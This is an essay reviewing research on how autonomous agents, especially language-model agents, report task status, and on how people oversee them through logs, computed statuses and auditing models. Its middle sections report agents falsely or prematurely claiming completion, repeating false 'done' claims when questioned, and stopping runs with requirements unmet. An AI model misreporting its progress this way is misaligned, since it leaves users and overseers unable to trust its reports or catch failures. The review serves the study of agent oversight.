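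The difference may depend on what users would do without the explanation. An explanation can save them effort if they would otherwise have to work something out themselves, but it gives them one more thing to follow if they could have ignored the agent for a while. Users should therefore most welcome a status when they would otherwise have to search a long recording or keep count by hand.

Looking back and forth also takes effort. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) asked online participants to monitor several drones. Participants reported higher demands when several events happened at once and at least one drone failed to respond correctly. Their workload during simultaneous events was lower if they didn't have to switch from the map to a video in a side panel. More events also meant more explanations, so the experiment can't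 separate the effort of reading from the effort of supervising. Still, the result is a good reason to put a drone's status next to the drone on the map instead of in a separate list.

### What a brief status could do for a busy user

The case for a status answer is strongest when the user has her own work and can't keep watching the agent. When she looks up, she needs to know what the agent has finished and what is still missing. The experiment with novices in Minecraft shows that a few words can make such a user faster, even if a fuller explanation would have taught her more.

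A task status might serve a user better than the phrase those novices saw. "Mine Andesite Stone" is out of date as soon as the agent does something else, so a user who looks away for a minute misses what the agent did in that time. A status includes the outcome of earlier steps. If "eventually axe in chest" is true, the user knows that the agent has delivered an axe, even if she wasn't watching. The benefit should be greatest when she can't see the agent, as with a robot in another room.

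Fernandes and Sardinha also cite some evidence from more serious work, a study by Mercado and others in which more transparent AI assistants improved trust and performance in controlling unmanned vehicles. Those assistants used explanations designed for that job, so the result is stronger evidence for giving users good information in general than for giving them statuses in particular.

### How it could distract or mislead

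One argument against giving a status during the task is that skilled users may not need it. An experienced builder can often tell what the agent has delivered by looking at the house, so a status would distract her without telling her anything new. The Minecraft experts' slower times are consistent with this. It may be better to explain the agent beforehand to people who will work with it for a long time.

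*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of preparing people to work with an AI teammate, using 60 participants and a fast-paced surveillance mission. Before the mission, participants read documentation about the agent, trained alongside it or had no preparation. Those who trained with the agent worked out much of what was in the documentation and were more willing to experiment, but felt they understood its internal processes less well. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with practice. Neither gives a user the current status of the agent's tasks, but both could reduce how much a display has to explain during the mission.

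Unwarranted trust is harder to assess, because nobody seems to have tested whether statuses cause it. The rule "battery always above 10%" shows how they could. Under LPT, this rule is open both when the battery is at 90% and when it is at 11%. A user who takes "open" to mean that all is well will get no warning until the rule is broken. The status is correct throughout, but a plain battery gauge would have shown her sooner that she needed to act.

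## Language-model agents that report their own progress

Many agents now in use are language models that work in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a file editor or a customer database, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its training usually includes reinforcement learning, after it has learned from large amounts of text. People can ask these agents in plain words how far they have got, but the answer may be wrong, even if the user understands it correctly.

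A language-model agent answers with a self-report. It can report that it has opened a door that is still shut, even when the software around it has a perfect record of what happened, because nothing forces its words to match that record. RSA and LPT cannot make this error when their labels are correct. A language model can also carry on working without answering the question.

### Four stages instead of a percentage

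Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested how well language models report their progress throughout a task. They defined progress as the stage the task has reached. The agent had to end every message to a customer with one of four tags.

| Tag | When the agent should use it |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | it is still gathering information |
| READY | it is about to act, and nothing has changed yet |
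| POST_OBS | something has changed, but the task is not done |
| COMPLETED | nothing remains to be done |

They added this instruction to τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, for example one whose mobile data is too slow. To find the correct tag for a message, a program replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and read the environment's state before reading the agent's tag. The state doesn't show whether the agent still needs information, so the program accepted either of the first two tags until the state changed.

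The correct tag is therefore a status computed from recorded facts. Under LPT, the task would be "open" at the first three stages and "true" at the last. This makes the experiment close to a direct comparison of self-reports with computed statuses, which is rare. But there is no tag for a failed task, so the experiment can't show whether agents report their failures.

### Behind in the middle, cautious at the end

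Eleven models did all 114 telecom tasks, and the analysis of a twelfth, Claude Opus 5, covered 106 of them. Four of the eleven added the tag to at most 10% of their messages. The other eight models, including Claude Opus 5, usually added it. Their tags were mostly right before anything had changed, but much less reliable after that.

| Model | Correct while the task was under way | Correct after completion |
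|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 64% |
| Grok 4.6 | 54% | 93% |

The middle figures for Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6 exclude runs with only one message at that stage. GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in a data format that the scoring program rejected, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about a third of cases. Astra scored zero at every stage under the strict rules. The table gives both models' scores with the wrapping removed, because a person reading the replies would have seen the tags.

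Five models did worst in the middle of the task. Of their wrong tags there, 82–90% named a stage the model had already left and the rest reported completion too early, so these models mostly understated their progress. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the reports also got worse as the work went on. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 31% of the time in the first fifth of the middle stage and 5% in the last. Errors tended to occur in the same runs. In 44–67% of these three models' runs with at least two messages at that stage, all of those messages had wrong tags. A user who asked several times in such a run would have got several wrong answers that seemed to confirm one another.

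Some of these errors may come from the tags. Suppose a phone has two faults and the agent has repaired the first. It now needs information about the second, so NEEDS_INFO is a natural report, although the instructions call for POST_OBS. Wang and colleagues found that runs with only wrong reports in the middle were most common in tasks with several faults, which fits this explanation. However, GPT-6 Astra got all of these reports right, so an agent can follow the instructions as written.

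The newest models' mistakes at the end of a task look more like caution. GPT-6 Astra failed to report completion 70 times. In 42 of these cases the customer hadn't yet indicated that the problem was solved, judging by a search for words such as "works" or "fixed", and in 18 the agent had handed the customer over to a human. The state of the simulated phone can show that a repair has worked before the agent finds out, so an agent that waits for the customer to confirm loses points in this test. Many users would still prefer it to one that declares success immediately.

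There is little sign that extended reasoning improves the reports. Most of the models ran with it off or at its lowest setting. Grok 4.6, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, was right about half the time midway through a task. Claude Opus 5 scored 89% at that stage in a separate run of 40 tasks with reasoning on, compared with 95% without it, though the simulated customer also differed.

The definition of progress greatly affects the results. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bishop and others in which agents that operate user interfaces estimated their progress at every step. People who checked a sample of 40 tasks judged 87% of the estimates correct. The low figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 therefore apply only to one reporting scheme, and a user who asks a looser question may get a correct answer more often.

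### Scripted tests and repeated questions

In a real conversation, the agent decides when to send a message, so the researchers can't choose when it reports its progress. For their second test, StageIF, they wrote 12 short scripts about scheduling and customer support and stopped each at fixed points. In one, a user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script stops after the meeting has been moved. The model should then report that it will notify the participants next, and it should tag the task as unfinished.

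Six of the seven models in the main analysis did significantly worse at the unfinished stages than at the end, by 29 to 89 percentage points. In the most extreme case, a model reported correctly at 98% of the finished checkpoints but at only 1–3% of those where it was ready to act or had completed one step. The models mostly failed by leaving the tag out or calling the next tool instead of reporting. Few of the failures were wrong tags, unlike in the customer-service test.

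A model that calls the next tool instead of reporting has skipped the report but told the user nothing false. In the meeting example, it would have sent the notifications the user wanted. The StageIF scores therefore measure whether a model reports when it is told to, which matters to software that waits for a report. If read as a measure of accuracy, they would greatly overstate how often delivered reports are wrong.

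The instruction to report may also have caused some of the silence. Models sometimes called a tool where the script expected them to speak even without the instruction, but the instruction made this more frequent in two of nine models. A reminder at the end of the prompt reduced missing tags but hardly affected the tool calls. Telling the model the correct stage didn't generally close the gap either. When models were to report in a plain sentence instead of a tag, they correctly stated that the task was "still in progress" or "complete" at 44% of the points where they should have, compared with 57% for the tag.

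Another of the tests is closer to a status query. The researchers took conversations in which a model had left out the tag and asked in a separate request what stage the task had reached. The model named the right stage in 98% of 2,654 requests. But the correct answer was always that the agent still needed information, so a model that gave this answer every time would have scored 100%.

When asked the same question, models repeated their false claim in all 820 cases where they had reported completion although work remained. When the researchers removed the earlier report from the conversation, the models were still right in less than 1% of cases. A user who doubts a model's "done" and asks "Are you sure?" therefore can't treat a repeated answer as independent evidence. The cases came from six models in scripted stories, so the figure doesn't show how often the question fails elsewhere.

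Changes in an agent's environment can also lead to false claims. In one comparison, the researchers removed the tool for the unfinished step and added a note that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was unfinished in both cases. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing remained for *them* to do. That reading is understandable, but a user who wants to know whether the participants have been told needs "completed" to mean that the whole task is done.

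### How agent software records "finished" and "stuck"

A wrong report matters more when a program acts on it. In one τ²-bench run without a simulated customer, the model called its "done" function when the measured connection speed was only 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. The software then stopped the run.

To find out how common this arrangement is, Wang and colleagues examined how 17 frameworks for building agents decide whether to continue. Thirteen normally rely on a signal from the model. Three compute the decision from the state of the software or a fixed limit, and the documentation of the last one doesn't settle the question. The signals take several forms:

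- CAMEL looks for a fixed phrase in the text;
- smolagents waits for the model to call a tool that submits the final answer;
- the OpenAI Agents SDK treats a text of the right type without a tool call as final.

The researchers picked the frameworks to cover widely used software, so the count is not an estimate for the whole market.

They also read the source code of five systems that ship in products for voice, home automation and coding. One of these, the coding agent OpenHands, defines the status "finished" as having completed the current task and "stuck" as being in a loop or unable to proceed. A separate detector can assign "stuck", but if the model sends a text without a tool call, the software records the run as finished. An agent that stops halfway to explain that a file is missing would get the same status as one that has completed its task.

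A status in an official-looking column may therefore be based only on the model's decision to stop calling tools. The software hasn't checked the result against the task. "Stopped" would be a more accurate label, and it would prompt the user to find out why the model stopped.

Wang and colleagues also tested different stopping rules, with 576 runs for each version. When a missing tag ended the session, the agents completed 41% of the tasks. When the software looked only for tool calls, they completed 54%, though nearly half of the runs stalled because the agent spoke to a user who had nothing to add. When the software used the recorded state to decide whether to stop, they completed 81% if its automatic message told the agent to use default values for missing information, but only 41% if it didn't. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of a computed status, because that instruction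 changed the result by 40 percentage points.

### What developers check during a run

Developers who use coding agents every day seldom ask them for progress reports. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Most never actively followed the agent's reasoning while it ran, and those who looked at the logs usually skimmed them.

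The signs developers did notice were indirect. An unusually long run, or a conversation with unusually many turns, suggested that the agent had gone off track. These signs are crude, but they don't depend on what the agent reports, which several developers had learned to treat with caution. One said that the agent's explanation of why it did something was wrong about 10% of the time, and that it sounded confident even when it was wrong.

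Noticing a problem early didn't necessarily let developers rescue the run. One developer found that an agent never got back on track after being redirected, so they had to stop it, improve the instructions and start again. If this is typical, a status during the run is mostly useful for deciding whether to let it continue. For that, a user needs a warning of failure more than a detailed list of finished steps.

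The developers put most of their effort into checking the result, and they used shortcuts to do it. Many assumed the agent had done what its plan described, and many took passing tests as proof that the code worked. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes, and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the technology. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed.

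Of these shortcuts, tests provide the best evidence because a program runs them on the actual code. A plan states only what the agent intended, and two models may make the same mistake. Tests are also the closest thing in these developers' work to the rules in RSA, and like those rules, they work only if someone writes the right ones. One developer who wanted to rely entirely on tests accepted that people would then have to take full responsibility for them. Agents can also write tests, but then the agent helps decide how its own work is checked.

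Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest is why they rarely monitored the agents live. Their habits may not suit overnight runs.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used agents in runs lasting from less than half an hour to more than 19 hours. All had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. Two described errors that a list of completed steps would not have shown. One had confirmed that the agent followed the plan but later found an error in the code that affected the result. Another discovered by accident that an experiment had used 20 samples instead of 2,000.

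### Finding answers in a log

Instead of asking a language-model agent for its status, a person can read the log of messages, tool calls and results that the software around it usually keeps. A long run produces more than most people want to read, so two recent experiments tested whether a better display helps.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows on a timeline how long the agent spent on each activity. They compared it with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent in the experiment. Eight people each looked at two finished runs, one in each interface. In one run the agent had trained a program to classify medical images, and in the other it had improved the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. Participants had to answer 14 or 15 questions per run about what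 the agent did, how it spent its time, which files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong.

| | AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.023 and p = 0.031), though one low score of 50% with the dashboard contributed to the difference in accuracy. Participants saved the most time, 74 seconds, on questions about the agent's output files. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration.

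This is good evidence that layout matters when people look things up, because the answers could be scored as right or wrong and both interfaces contained the same kinds of information. But the participants worked with completed runs and a list of questions, with hints about where to look, while somebody who checks on a running agent has to think of the question first. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because there were only eight participants and they were fairly similar.

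### Stepping through a long run

Atlas is a workspace for researchers who return to an agent's run after hours away. It shows the run as a tree with the user's goal at the root. Each turn of the agent is a node, and side branches mark directions that the agent postponed or ruled out. The user can step through the turns in order, with a card for each that describes what the agent did and why, how the step relates to the goal and what came of it. The user can also ask questions about the current step. Of the systems for language-model agents discussed here, Atlas comes closest to a query at a chosen moment.

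Fourteen researchers each submitted two research goals. An agent worked on each goal for an average of 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, mostly papers it had found, but also hypotheses, experiments and findings. Each researcher then had 20 minutes to review one run in Atlas and 20 minutes to review one in an ordinary workspace with a chat and a file viewer. They could question the agent in both.

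| Median rating | Atlas | Ordinary workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions (7 is best) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Making sense of its output (7 is best) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 8.8 | 12.0 |

All but one participant preferred Atlas overall. Three found it easier to stay oriented in the ordinary workspace, and two of those three said they were still learning the new one.

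The ordinary workspace also contained the directions that the agent had ruled out, but participants didn't find them in the agent's running commentary. This is encouraging for status displays, which likewise only rearrange what is already in the trace. However, Suh and colleagues measured what participants felt they understood and didn't check whether it was correct. They also tested the whole workspace at once, so the results don't show whether walking through the steps or asking about them helped.

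Six participants went on to use Atlas in their own work for about a week. One of them had concluded from the agent's summary in the chat that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree revealed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data. This is only one case, but it shows that a record can reveal a failure that someone relying on the agent's self-report could miss.

Even the tree is partly a self-report, because the agent writes the reasons on its branches and decides whether to call a direction "ruled out" or "postponed". A user can check the trace left by a failed attempt to fetch data, but it is much harder to establish whether the agent dropped a hypothesis for the reason it recorded.

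### Three sources for one answer

In the meeting example, the agent has moved the meeting but has not notified anyone when the user asks for the status of the task. The agent might report, "All done, the meeting is now on Friday." The log would show a successful call to the calendar and no call to the notification tool. Given suitable labels, LPT would mark "eventually meeting moved" as true and "eventually participants notified" as open.

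| | Self-report | Log kept by the software | Status computed from rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the task | the model, by interpreting the request | nobody, although the software's makers decide what "finished" means | the people who write the labels and rules |
| What can go wrong | the report is missing, out of date or premature | a call succeeds without having the intended effect, or the user overlooks something | a label is wrong, or a rule is missing or badly worded |
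| What the user can verify | nothing from the answer alone | which calls the agent made and what they returned | each rule against the labels, and the labels against the log |

The self-report is the only one of these that works for any task without preparation. It can also cover things nobody thought to record, such as the agent's doubts about an instruction. For a quick and harmless job, it may be all the user needs. Its great disadvantage is that an accurate report and an invented one look the same. End users in the experiments tended to over-rely on advice, which makes this worse.

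The log is better evidence, but the user must work out what its events mean for the task. Missing events are especially hard to spot. In the meeting example, the user would have to notice, perhaps among hundreds of entries, that the agent never called the notification tool. A computed status is most useful here, because an unmet goal stays on the list as "open" whether or not anything happened.

Rules suit the meeting well, since "notified" is easy to define. But if the label becomes true when the program sends an email, it stays true even if the email bounces. Rules suit research much less, because no label can record that the agent has understood why a method fails. Some Atlas participants found that neither interface was better for judging whether the findings really addressed their goal. With either one, they had to read the documents and decide for themselves.

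### Combining the sources

Each source fails in a different way, so one can be used to check another. The simplest combination is a self-report in which the agent cites its evidence. The agent would say that it has notified the participants and point to the tool call, rather than just say "all done". If it never made the call, the user or a program could then detect that. LogicGuard, the rule checker for Minecraft, also pairs a language model with computed verdicts, but not for a human reader.

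AgentGUI makes a more complete attempt by supplementing the display with an automatic "manager", a second language model that audits the agent's work when the user asks or at set intervals while the agent is idle. The manager breaks the task into criteria it can verify, collects evidence from the log and the files, and judges each criterion. It then either marks the task as solved or sends the agent back to work with its report. This produces something like a list of statuses without anyone writing temporal logic.

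Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on agents that had to produce 15 files from an invented patient's records. The agents used four small versions of the Qwen3.5 model, with 50 runs each.

| Size of the agent's model (billions of parameters) | Completion before the audit | Completion after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 98% |

The largest gain came from the audit detecting missing files. The model with 4 billion parameters tended to save files to locations that the system blocked, and an agent that relied on its own report would have stopped there. However, the scoring program only checked whether the files existed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the manager can recognise a file with wrong contents. The paper also doesn't test giving the agent another turn without an audit, so some of the gain may come from the extra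 turn.

The manager also has some of the problems of a self-report. It too is a language model, and it sets the criteria for the task. If it overlooks a requirement, the list of satisfied criteria will still look complete to the user. Its evidence includes the log, which contains the agent's own claims of success. Its verdicts would be easier to trust if the user approved the criteria before the run started and the manager accepted only files and tool results as evidence. A program could then check the simplest criteria, such as whether a file exists, and leave the manager to judge only those that no rule can check.
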